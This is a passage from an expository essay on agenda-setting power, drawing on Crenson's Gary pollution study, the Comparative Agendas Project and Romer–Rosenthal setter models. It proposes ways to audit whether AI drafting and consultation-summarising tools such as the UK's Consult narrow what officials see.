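Greer gives several reasons for this. Hatcher did not control the Board of Health for his first three years and had no council majority in his first term. His aides gave water a low priority, and city hall knew little about the state of the river. There was no strong local pressure, because Gary's environmental reformers were concentrating on air pollution, which was more acute. Greer lists fear of U.S. Steel last, and only that reason closely resembles Crenson's mechanism. The reformers' focus on air crowded out water, even though both were collective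 issues, which Crenson had found usually help each other.

By then U.S. Steel was no longer passive. It asked for a rehearing when the state ordered it to stop discharging inadequately treated waste, won on appeal, and obtained repeated extensions of a federal deadline. In June 1971 the city's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, arrived at the mill with a search warrant to take water samples, and the plant superintendent angrily called it a "raid". State and federal authorities did not act on the results, and Bornstein later resigned, partly because he felt city hall did not support him. A company can rely on its reputation while nobody challenges it, but that may not be enough once someone does. Raising an issue also does not guarantee action on it. By 1971 Hatcher's platform promised an ordinance only "if it seems advisable".

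Other researchers have studied single communities. *Power, quiescence, and pollution* examines Blackwell, Oklahoma, where a closed smelter left lead, zinc and cadmium contamination. It describes proactive and coercive methods of keeping residents quiet, unlike U.S. Steel's early inaction. Andrew Hurley's history of Gary, *Environmental Inequalities*, focuses on how unequal burdens of pollution became established within one city. Citywide averages can hide these inequalities, because a city with moderate pollution overall can have terrible air in the neighborhoods with the least say. Both studies add mechanisms to Crenson's account, but neither repeats his comparison across 51 cities.

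### A matched comparison for drafting tools

Crenson's method can work for AI drafting if researchers choose a subject as carefully as he did. Lukes gives three reasons why air pollution in Gary was a favorable case: hardly anyone disputes that poisoning is bad for people, it is more than plausible that residents with a choice and better information would have avoided it, and comparable people elsewhere did act. Pedestrian injuries meet these conditions reasonably well, and police and hospitals count them.

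Suppose that some town councils begin to use an AI tool to draft their traffic reports. Researchers want to know whether the tool makes councils less likely to raise pedestrian injuries as a subject. They would proceed in this way:

1. Match each council that adopts the tool with one that does not, on population, road budget, powers over roads and the rate of pedestrian injuries.
2. Record each year whether each council raised the subject at a meeting or in a report, for several years before and after adoption.
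3. Compare the change among the adopters with the change among the others.

The third step is a difference-in-differences estimate. A before-and-after comparison would mix the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that happened in those years, such as a national road safety campaign. Subtracting the change among non-adopters removes whatever affected both groups equally. The non-adopters show what the adopters would probably have done without the tool. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of how AI advice can reduce a person's control, uses a similar baseline, defined by what would happen by default.

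Staggered adoption strengthens the comparison. If one group of councils adopts in 2027, another in 2028 and a third in 2029, a single event in any of those years cannot easily explain a drop that follows adoption in all three groups. Crenson could not make this kind of comparison because U.S. Steel did not arrive in different cities at different times.

Here is an invented example, in which the figures are the percentage of councils that raised pedestrian injuries during the year:

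| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councils that adopted the tool | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Councils that did not | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −10 points |

Both groups raised the subject less often, and researchers attribute the shared 2-point fall to something other than the tool. They estimate that adoption caused the remaining 10 points of the fall among adopting councils. Of 100 adopting councils, 18 raised the subject, compared with the 28 expected without the tool.

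Detecting an effect of this size requires many councils. With 100 in each group, if we treat each council's result in each year as an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −27 to +7 points, so the result could easily be noise. With 400 in each group, it runs from about −19 to −1. Matching and repeated observation can narrow these ranges, but a study with only 51 cities would probably miss an effect of this size.

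### What would break the estimate

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the tool the adopters' rate would have changed by as much as the others' did. It fails if councils adopt the tool because they have just lost their planning staff, since a council with fewer planners may raise fewer subjects anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, but researchers can check whether the two groups' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the adopters' rate was already falling 6 points a year faster than the others' and would have kept doing so, the tool accounts for only 4 of the 10 points.

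Matching on a single year can bias the comparison. Suppose the adopters usually raise pedestrian injuries about 20% of the time but reached 30% in the year researchers used for matching, perhaps after a widely reported accident. Their rate would have drifted back toward 20% with or without the tool, but the drop could be wrongly attributed to it. Matching on several years reduces this risk.

The tool might also make streets safer. If it suggests better crossings and injuries fall, councils will have less reason to raise the subject, and the same −10 points will reflect that improvement. Researchers therefore need to keep measuring injuries after adoption. They also need people to read a sample of the reports, because a tool may write "vulnerable road users" where officials used to write "pedestrians", and a keyword search would mistake the new wording for less discussion of the subject.

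Staggered adoption can also hide the tool's effect. Suppose the tool lowers the rate by 5 points in its first year and another 5 in its second, and nothing else changes. In 2028, the rate falls by 5 points both in councils that adopt that year and in those that adopted in 2027. Researchers who use the earlier adopters as the comparison group will find no effect, although the tool has lowered the rate in both groups. They can avoid this error by comparing each new group only with councils that have not yet adopted.

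The most serious difficulty with AI systems is that non-adopters may use the same models. A council can refuse to buy the drafting tool while its officials paste reports into a chatbot built on the same model. AI tools are already common in public sector work, so many apparent non-adopters are probably partial adopters.

In the invented example, if half the officials at non-adopting councils had privately used the same model after the tool arrived, with the same effect on what they wrote, those councils would have received half the effect. The 10-point difference between the groups would then be only the other half, making the full effect −20 points. Without the model, the subject's share would have risen from 30% to 38% in both groups. Subtracting 20 points gives the adopters' 18%, and subtracting 10 gives the non-adopters' 28%. The same observed figures would therefore imply twice the estimated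 effect, and a rise in interest instead of a slight decline.

If every official at the non-adopting councils used the model, both groups would fall equally and the estimate would be zero, however strong the effect. The method therefore works worst when a model's influence is widest. Researchers can partly correct for this by recording which model each official used rather than which tool the council bought. They can also look for councils that effectively ban AI drafting, or compare towns whose tools run on different models. When a supplier replaces the model behind its tool, all its customers change on the same date, and customers of other suppliers can serve as the comparison group. Officials may also copy reports from other towns, so some of the influence will still reach the comparison group.

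The comparison will miss another effect, which follows from Lukes's distinction between two ways of exercising power. When two causes are each enough to produce an outcome, removing either one alone would not change it, although both are at work. If a council dominated by motorists has never discussed pedestrian injuries, a tool that omits the subject will not change its behavior, and the estimated effect for that council will be zero. The omission may begin to matter only after an election replaces the motorists.

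Even if the estimate survives all these checks, a fall of 10 points would not show that the tool suppressed anything. The tool may have crowded the subject out, for example by making parking rules so easy to draft that they fill the meetings. Counts of the other subjects on the agenda, covered in the next section, would help to distinguish the two. Repeating the drafting requests with and without the tool's standing instructions would show whether the omission begins in the drafts. The rate at which councils raise a subject also does not measure what they are still able to do. In the model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, agenda control shrinks what a person can guarantee, and a councilor who can still put pedestrian injuries on the agenda has kept that guarantee.

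Lukes thought that someone can exercise power without knowing the consequences, provided that they could have found out. He thought a drug company could be responsible for harms it had failed to investigate, but he did not hold cigarette companies responsible for the years before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. A supplier of drafting tools may not know that its customers have stopped discussing pedestrian injuries. But if it has several hundred customers and a record of when each signed up, it could run much of this comparison itself, so its ignorance would be closer to the drug company's.

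## Issue attention: which subjects reach the agenda

A council may stop discussing pedestrian injuries because parking rules now fill its meetings. To find out whether this has happened, a researcher has to classify everything on the agenda and measure how much attention each subject gets. Political scientists have done this for governments since the 1990s. Researchers can use the same method to check an AI system that condenses thousands of public comments for officials.

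### The Comparative Agendas Project

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed subjects such as nuclear power and smoking through decades of press coverage and congressional hearings. To do the same for every subject, they needed one set of categories, so they wrote a codebook. Researchers in other countries adapted it, and their work became the Comparative Agendas Project. The project covers over twenty countries, in some cases back to the Second World War, according to the catalogue description of *Comparative Policy Agendas*. Depending on the country, the teams classify laws, bills, hearings, parliamentary questions, speeches, budgets or newspaper front pages.

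The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* has 220 subtopics, each under one of 21 major topics. A coder reads an item, such as the summary of a hearing, and gives it the code that fits best. If 30 of a legislature's 600 hearings in a year get the transportation code, transportation has 5% of the attention.

The Comparative Agendas Project's shared codebook is a compromise. Bevan's *Gone Fishing* describes the project as a set of many projects with no central administration. Across 15 of them, the number of subtopics had reached about 450, and some subjects did not fit clearly under one topic. Immigration, for example, can be a matter of civil rights in one country and of labor in another that relies on seasonal workers. Coverage is also uneven. The Portuguese data on the project's *Portugal* page stop in 2015, too early to show any effect of AI drafting.

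To check reliability, two people code the same items separately and count how often they agree. Raw agreement can overstate reliability because some of it happens by chance. Suppose 85% of items belong to one topic and 5% to each of three others. Two coders who guessed in those proportions without reading the items would still agree 73% of the time (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Coders who agree on 80% of these items have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.26, which is poor.

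Language models can now do some of the coding. Gunes and Florczak (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sort congressional bills and hearings into the project's major topics. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 83%, depending on the model and on how much people helped. The 83% applied only to the 65% of items on which the two models agreed, so people would still have had to code the rest. Newer models probably do better. But two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a code is correct than agreement between two people working independently.

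### How concentrated an agenda is

The attention share of topic *i* is p_i = n_i / N, where n_i is the number of items on that topic and N is the number of items on the whole agenda. Shannon entropy combines all the shares into one figure:

H = −Σ p_i ln(p_i)

H is zero when one topic receives all the attention and highest when all topics receive equal shares. Because its units are hard to interpret, researchers often convert it to exp(H), the effective number of topics. This is the number of equally sized topics that would produce the same entropy.

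| Agenda | H | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Four topics with 0.25 each | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Four topics with 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| The second agenda, with its largest topic split into two equal halves | 1.18 | 3.2 |

The first two agendas both have four topics, but the second is slightly narrower than one with two equal topics. The last row describes the same meetings as the second. Someone has only divided "roads" into "road building" and "road repairs", and the effective number has risen from 1.8 to 3.2. Comparisons of entropy are therefore meaningful only between agendas coded with the same codebook. (Researchers can also apply the formula to the options within one decision, which is a separate use.)

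A more serious weakness of entropy for studying nondecisions is that a topic with a share of zero adds nothing to H. If a town never discusses air pollution, its entropy is the same whether or not the codebook has a category for it. So entropy shows how concentrated the agenda is among the subjects that reached it, but not which subjects are missing.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

Baumgartner and Jones called their account of policy change punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. A legislature can attend to only a few matters at a time, so most subjects stay with specialists, who adjust policy a little each year while problems build up. Eventually an accident, a campaign or a new way of describing a problem draws wide attention to it, and policy changes abruptly. Rules that make action difficult, such as requiring multiple votes, strengthen this pattern because pressure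 has to build for longer before policy changes.

To test punctuated equilibrium theory, researchers calculate how much each topic's share of the agenda, or its budget, changed from one year to the next, then pool the changes for all topics and years. If governments responded in proportion to many small, independent influences, the changes would roughly follow a normal distribution. Punctuated equilibrium predicts more tiny and huge changes than a normal distribution would have, and fewer moderate ones.

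The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value usually means heavier tails. But a deviation ten times the typical size counts ten thousand times as much as a typical one, so one extreme year can dominate the result.

Researchers therefore often prefer L-kurtosis, which uses ranked values without raising them to powers. It is based on many random samples of four changes, each sorted from lowest to highest. L-kurtosis takes the average distance between the highest and lowest values, subtracts three times the average distance between the middle two, and scales the result by the overall spread. It is 0.12 for a normal distribution and cannot exceed 1.

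Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) measured kurtosis in 15 American series, including budgets, several stages of lawmaking, election results and stock market returns. All had higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, and it was generally higher in institutions where it was harder to act. A double-exponential distribution (kurtosis 6, L-kurtosis 0.24) was the best fit for every series except budget changes, which had even heavier tails.

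A heavy tail is not clear evidence of punctuation, because pooling topics that differ in volatility can also produce one. Suppose yearly changes are normally distributed in every topic, with a standard deviation of 1 point in nine out of ten topics and 5 points in the tenth. No topic is punctuated, and each has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 16.

Percentage changes can also mislead when counts are small. A topic that goes from one hearing to five has grown by 400%, which looks like a punctuation but may reflect one active committee chair. And a government that responded promptly to every problem would still produce a heavy-tailed distribution of changes in attention if the problems were wars and financial crashes.

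Differences between institutions are better evidence than any single value. If laws change more abruptly than news coverage of the same subjects, the lawmaking process probably adds some of the abruptness. This would show that subjects have to wait for attention, but not that anyone kept them waiting.

### Comparing an agenda with public concern

Researchers need a comparison to judge whether 3% of council business is a high or low share for housing. Surveys that ask people to name the most important problem provide one. If 18% of residents name housing, its share of council business is a sixth of its share of survey answers.

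Carpenter's *Agenda Democracy* (2023) gives a reason to care about this gap. He defines agenda democracy by how closely the agenda a government acts on matches the people's own, and by whether people in all their variety can contest and change it. He suggests asking how far apart the two agendas are, whether people have equal prospects of getting an item onto the agenda, and whether the gaps last. Attention shares can help measure the size and duration of the gaps if surveys repeat the question over many years. They help little with equality, because a subject's share does not show whose effort put it there.

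How long an issue is neglected matters because every agenda leaves things out, and Carpenter doesn't consider that undemocratic in itself. A council that neglects housing for a year while it rebuilds after a flood has set a priority, but twenty years of neglect while residents keep naming housing as a problem is closer to the nondecisions Bachrach and Baratz described. Carpenter cites research finding that authoritarian institutions durably confine attention to problems whose discussion does not threaten the regime, which is almost Bachrach and Baratz's idea of "safe" issues.

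This partly answers the pluralists, because a lasting gap between concern and attention gives a numerical measure for Polsby's test of what residents wanted and did not get. A claim of neglect can also fail if the gap turns out to be small.

But the gap could have several causes. The council may have no power over housing, or a regional body may handle it. Another subject may have displaced it from the agenda, or the landlords may have made sure that nobody raised it. To find out which, researchers would still need to compare towns, as Crenson did, and look for the mechanism.

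The measure also fails where fear or habit has silenced the public. Carpenter recounts that Schattschneider thought people were unlikely to start a fight if they were certain of severe punishment, so apparent unanimity could be a form of repression. If residents have stopped naming a problem, the survey and the council's agenda will both omit it, and the gap will be zero.

Finally, the codebook limits what the count can reveal. Its highways subtopic covers construction, maintenance and safety, so a legislature could replace every hearing on pedestrian deaths with one on new lanes without changing the subtopic's share. Housing could take up a fifth of a council's time without rent control ever coming up. Boydstun's *NYT Front Page Policy Agendas Codebook* works around this by adding separate yes-or-no markers to each story for matters that cut across the topics, such as Hurricane Katrina,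 the Enron scandal and immigration. These markers work well for subjects a researcher already has in mind, but they miss subjects nobody has thought of.

### Consult and the condensing of public comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult groups the answers to each question into candidate themes and condenses these into a shorter list, which officials revise and approve. A language model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to every answer, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up. Geist (2026) notes in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258* that Canada's government also used AI to assess responses to its 30-day consultation on AI strategy, which raised further doubts about the exercise.

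The dashboard acts as an agenda for officials who do not read the submissions. They depend on it to know which subjects people raised, so they will give less attention to a theme that Consult undercounts.

Evaluators have compared Consult with human reviewers using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of Consult's themes that the reviewer also assigned, and recall is the proportion of the reviewer's themes that Consult also assigned. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators average F1 over all the answers.

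Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covered a consultation on health and disability benefits, was much larger, with 125 reviewers. Between these two evaluations, the tool sorted evidence for the Independent Water Commission, a review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the scores from that review.

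| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer (F1) | One reviewer against another (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups of reviewers | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. But in the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw Consult's themes beside each answer and changed them if they thought it necessary. The median review took 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 in the benefits consultation. People tend to stay close to a suggestion, so the scores probably overstate how well Consult would match someone who labeled the answers from scratch.

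The two benefits scores also come from different phases, and experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. For answers submitted through a campaign website, Consult's F1 was 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first phase, and about 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. Better themes may explain the increase, but reviewers may also have become more willing to accept what they were shown. According to the water announcement, Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is also uneven, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one.

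A blind test, in which people label the answers without seeing the tool's labels, removes the first problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* tested the department's tool both blind and with the labels visible.

### Comparing shares in submissions and summaries

A tool can have a high F1 score and still lose a whole subject. Suppose 1,000 people each raise one subject, and 40 of them ask for rent control. If a tool labels those 40 answers "housing supply" and the rest correctly, its average F1 is 0.96, but rent control falls from 4% of answers to none. The benefits evaluation would probably have missed this even when it compared theme rankings, because it excluded themes that made up less than 5% of answers.

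A better check is to divide a subject's share of the summary by its share of the submissions. A ratio of 1 means the summary preserved the subject's weight, and a ratio below 1 means the summary reduced it. The Scottish evaluation published enough counts to calculate this ratio for the themes of its second question, with the reviewers' corrected labels standing in for the submissions. Each share is a fraction of all the theme labels assigned.

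| Theme | Consult's share | Reviewers' share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.1% (318) | 24.3% (250) | 1.36 |
| B | 28.9% (277) | 32.0% (329) | 0.90 |
| C | 11.4% (109) | 13.8% (142) | 0.82 |
| The other seven together | 26.7% (256) | 29.9% (307) | 0.89 |

Consult gave theme A over a third more weight than the reviewers did, and about 9% of all labels would have to change for the two distributions to match. Theme A ranked first on Consult's list, while theme B ranked first on the reviewers'. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on rankings as negligible, since no theme moved more than one place. That is fair if officials treat the top two themes as equally important, but if a minister remembers only the top theme, which one they remember would depend on whose list they were given.

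The effective number of themes is 5.9 by Consult's counts and 6.4 by the reviewers', so the tool narrowed the agenda only slightly. The leading theme also changed, which this measure does not capture.

Small changes in rank also matter more when a summary has a cutoff. The fifth and sixth themes swapped places, so a top-five summary would have included theme D using Consult's counts and theme F using the reviewers'. The Water Commission's published summary lists only the top five themes for its open questions.

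The Scottish evaluation also contains the most direct evidence on missing subjects. Reviewers and Consult used the label "Other" for answers that fitted no approved theme. Across all the questions, reviewers used it 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a convenient way to file negative comments. But when the reviewers revisited these answers, they often found that Consult's long list had contained a suitable theme, which was lost when the list was condensed or officials revised it. A check for omissions therefore needs the long list as well as the final one.

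In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, and the evaluators took this to mean that the themes were sufficiently exhaustive. That is about 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in that phase. They might be scattered remarks or mostly concern a single subject, and only reading them would show which. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability, at 4.41% and 4.39%, so the list of themes did not miss one group's answers noticeably more often than the other's. It was somewhat higher, at 5.80%, for people who preferred not to say. The evaluators compared rates only by disability status. Computer Weekly reports that evaluators of the transport department's tool warned that a language model may do worse on poor English or slang.

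For a new consultation, an auditor could check a summary in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the submissions, separately for campaign responses and individual ones.
2. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the tool's labels, and let them add subjects.
3. Calculate each subject's share in the sample and in the summary, using the same unit for both, such as the percentage of respondents who raised it.
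4. Divide the summary's share by the sample's, and read the submissions behind any ratio far from 1.

The sample has to be fairly large. For a subject that 4% of people raise, a sample of 400 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 6%. A subject that only 0.5% raise has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample. For the water consultation, experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results on more than 50,000 responses. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers, which is enough for common subjects. For *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, who wants people to check that the themes are accurate. That check needs to include a search for themes missing from the list.

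### Submissions are a different agenda from public concern

An accurate summary of the submissions can still give a misleading picture of what the public wants. In a 2023 UK consultation on tobacco and vaping, bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, and all but two of these picked the same option against restricting disposable vapes. *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (IBTimes UK) reports that after officials removed the bot responses, 79.6% of those remaining supported restrictions. If the bot responses had stayed in, a tool that accurately summarized all the submissions would have reported support of about 19%.

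Genuine campaigns shift the shares too. Of the 50,114 responses that the Independent Water Commission (2025) received, about 96% came through four campaigns. The respondents had real concerns, but their numbers partly reflect the size of the campaigns' mailing lists. A representative survey better measures how many people care about a subject, while consultations are better at uncovering subjects that survey designers did not think to ask about.

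### Nationalisation and the water review

The water consultation is a useful case because nationalisation kept coming up even though the review was not allowed to consider it. The review's terms of reference, the UK government's *Independent commission on the water sector regulatory system* (2024), ruled it out four months before the public could submit anything, citing its high cost, a lack of evidence that it would improve matters, and the delay it would cause.

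Respondents still raised nationalisation in their written answers. One question asked which changes to economic regulation would improve the industry, and invited people who chose "other" to explain. Of the 396 explanations, 46% mentioned nationalisation, more than four times as many as mentioned the next most common theme. Nationalisation was also the most common theme in the written answers on how to make bills fair and how to attract investment.

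These percentages are shares of only the people who wrote something. The 46% is about 182 people, or 14% of the 1,293 who answered the question. On support for vulnerable customers, 41% of the written explanations mentioned nationalisation, but that is only about 3% of the 41,672 people who answered, since most just ticked a box. People who wrote in probably did so because their preferred answer was missing from the list. A high share of write-ins therefore suggests that the options were incomplete, but it is a poor measure of public support.

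Nationalisation appears repeatedly near the top of the published summary, so Consult did not hide the subject. It disappeared later, when the review made 88 recommendations that instead covered matters such as regulation and infrastructure, as New Statesman (2025) reported. The government excluded full nationalisation from consideration. An auditor who compared only the submissions and the recommendations might have blamed the AI tool. Tracking the subject's share in the submissions, the summary and the recommendations shows that the terms of reference were responsible.

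Attention shares cannot show whether this was a nondecision, because that depends on what happened before those terms were written. The government announced the exclusion and gave its reasons, so opponents had a public decision to attack, which counts against calling it a nondecision in the narrow sense. Helm, in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, offers another reason for the exclusion, which is that the government feared overwhelming support for nationalisation within Labour. If he is right, ministers kept the question out of the review because they expected an answer they did not want, which is much closer to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision.

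## Proposal power: what a drafter gains when others can only accept or reject

Even after a council takes up a subject, it may see only one proposal. If the council can only accept or reject that proposal, the drafter can often get more than the council would have chosen. How much more depends on the reversion point (what happens if the council says no) and on what other options are available.

### The setter model

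*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models a school superintendent or public works bureau, called the setter, that puts a budget to local voters. The setter wants the largest possible budget and knows what the voters want. The voters vote only once, and if they reject the budget, spending goes to a level that the law specifies and the setter cannot change, such as last year's budget or zero.

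Suppose a drafter proposes a roads budget to a town council, on a scale from 0 to 100. The council would most like to spend 50 and judges any other budget by its distance from 50. The drafter wants 100. If the council rejects the proposal, the budget will be 20, which is called the reversion point.

1. If the council rejects the proposal, it gets 20, which is 30 points from its ideal.
2. It therefore accepts any budget within 30 points of 50, which means anything from 20 to 80. (Assume that it says yes when it is indifferent.)
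3. The drafter offers 80, the highest of these, and it passes.

In general, if the ratifier's ideal is *r* and the reversion point *q* is below it, the highest acceptable proposal is 2*r* − *q*. The drafter offers that or its own ideal, whichever is lower. If *q* is at or above *r*, no higher proposal can pass.

The council gains nothing from the deal, since 80 is as far from its ideal as 20. With a reversion point of 40, it would refuse anything above 60, so the drafter would offer 60. A reversion point closer to the council's ideal therefore leads to a smaller budget.

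If the reversion point stays at 20 but a councilor proposes a second budget of 55, the drafter can get no more than 55, because the council prefers 55 to 80. A second budget of 90 would have changed nothing. The number of options therefore matters less here than whether any of them is close to what the council wants.

| Reversion point | Second option | Adopted budget | Distance from the council's ideal |
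|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | none | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

A drafter who wants a large budget has no reason to add the second option. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) derived the prediction that a setter who may put either one or two budgets to the voters should put only one. Voters also need to know how to use an added option. According to *Sophisticated Voting on Competing Ballot Measures* (2010), a competing ballot proposal can bring the result closer to what the median voter wants if people vote strategically, but if they vote naively, opponents can use it to block change.

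Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the fallback after a "no" vote is then some service rather than none. They also concluded that zero-base budgeting, which makes every program justify its whole budget from zero, may strengthen an agency that provides something legislators cannot bear to lose. In their example of a town replacing a bridge, the worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for the new one, and if it is bad enough, they approve a sum that every one of them would prefer to reduce.

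### Measuring the gain

The drafter's gain is the distance between the adopted outcome and the outcome that open choice would have produced. When voters disagree only about how much to spend, open choice leads to the median voter's ideal budget, because a majority prefers it to any other. In the table, the gains are 30, 10 and 5.

A drafter can have agenda control even when its gain is zero. If the drafter and the council both want to spend 50, the drafter will propose 50, and the council will never find out what would have happened if the two had disagreed. The distance measures what the drafter got, which can be much less than it could have got.

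Researchers cannot observe what voters would choose under open proposals, but Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test that does not require it. If anyone can make proposals, voters should end up near the same budget whatever the fallback, which is the budget that takes effect if voters reject the proposal. If a setter controls the proposal, spending should be higher where the fallback is worse for voters. Researchers therefore need places that have similar voters but different fallbacks.

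### Oregon's school budgets

In Oregon, a school district could spend up to a legal limit without asking its voters. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and rose by 6% a year, so districts with similar needs in the 1970s could have very different fallbacks if voters rejected a budget. Many had a fallback of zero.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after adjusting for income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of students per family. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The threat of closure was real, because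 failed votes had closed schools for months in some districts.

Above the threshold, the results do not fit the simple model. A 10% higher fallback was associated with proposals nearly 2% higher, while the worked example predicts lower ones. Romer and Rosenthal had suggested that, when turnout is uncertain, a higher fallback could either raise or lower proposals. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that a disastrous fallback helps the setter, but they only weakly support the claim that each small improvement in the fallback lowers the budget.

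Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. It included state aid averaging $229 per student, but they voted almost as if that money did not exist. If they had known about it, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. The setters' advantage came partly from voters who thought that rejecting the budget would be worse than it was. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extended the setter model to cases like this, where only the setter knows what will follow a rejection and voters have to look for clues in the proposal.

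Voters who rejected a budget did not usually get a much smaller one. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote and the other 42 voted again. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same budget and three proposed a larger one. Only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget within four votes. Ladha and colleagues suggest that setters may have expected a larger and more favorable turnout at later votes, including from parents who feared that the schools would close.

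A change in Oregon law provides a stronger test than the 1971 comparison, which may have missed other ways in which districts that spent little in 1916 differ from the rest. Education Week (1989) reported that rejected levies had forced schools to shut several times. In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a "safety net" with 55.54% of the vote (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*). Until 1990, it let a district whose budget failed spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The test is stronger because the safety net changed the fallback in the same districts while officials still wrote the proposals.

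Some setters took less than they could. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed spending closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that in Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, school spending depended on the decisions of school boards and administrators as well as on the characteristics of the median voter.

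### Control over the order of votes

A drafter may also control a series of votes. Suppose three councilors rank four plans for the jammed main street as follows, from best to worst:

| Ann | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | One-way system | Bus lane |
| Bypass | Bus lane | Leave it alone |
| One-way system | Leave it alone | Bypass |
| Bus lane | Bypass | One-way system |

The drafter wants the bypass, and each councilor simply votes for whichever of the two plans on offer they prefer. The drafter first proposes a bus lane, and Ben and Cora vote for it over leaving the street alone. Ann and Ben then vote for a one-way system over the bus lane, and Ann and Cora vote for the bypass over the one-way system. The council ends up choosing the bypass by majority vote, even though all three councilors would rather have left the street alone.

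McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when voters choose over several dimensions at once, such as how much to spend and where to spend it, a series of majority votes can normally lead from almost any starting point to almost any end point. McKelvey concluded that whoever picks the sequence can therefore reach nearly any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

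When voters disagree only about the size of a budget, each winning proposal brings it closer to what the median voter wants. If the median voter wants 50 and the current budget is 60, only a proposal between 40 and 60 can win. When voters disagree about two or more issues, there is usually no middle point that beats every alternative. Some majority will support a small step in almost any direction, so the drafter can choose a sequence of steps that leads away from the center.

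Councilors who foresee the bypass may reject the bus lane. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work showing that voters' foresight limits what the drafter can get if it must fix the sequence of proposals in advance. In the example, the drafter could get the one-way system but not the bypass.

Ali and colleagues then let the drafter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Foresight no longer protects the council. If it rejects the bus lane with two votes left, those votes will end in the one-way system, and a majority prefers the bypass to that. So a majority accepts the bus lane, knowing that it leads to the bypass. With enough rounds, the drafter always gets its favorite plan, provided that for every other plan there is an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. In the standard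 spatial model, this condition almost always holds when there are at least three dimensions.

The result depends on a deadline, because the drafter has much less power if the council can reopen the question forever. Feld, Grofman and Miller also argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, in practice, moving a series of votes toward the center is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

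These results concern groups. A single official with consistent preferences cannot accept a series of changes that leads back to an earlier draft, because each accepted change is an improvement by the official's own standards. Asking for several drafts is therefore safer for one person working with a chatbot than for a council that votes on each draft in turn.

### Bills that never reach a vote

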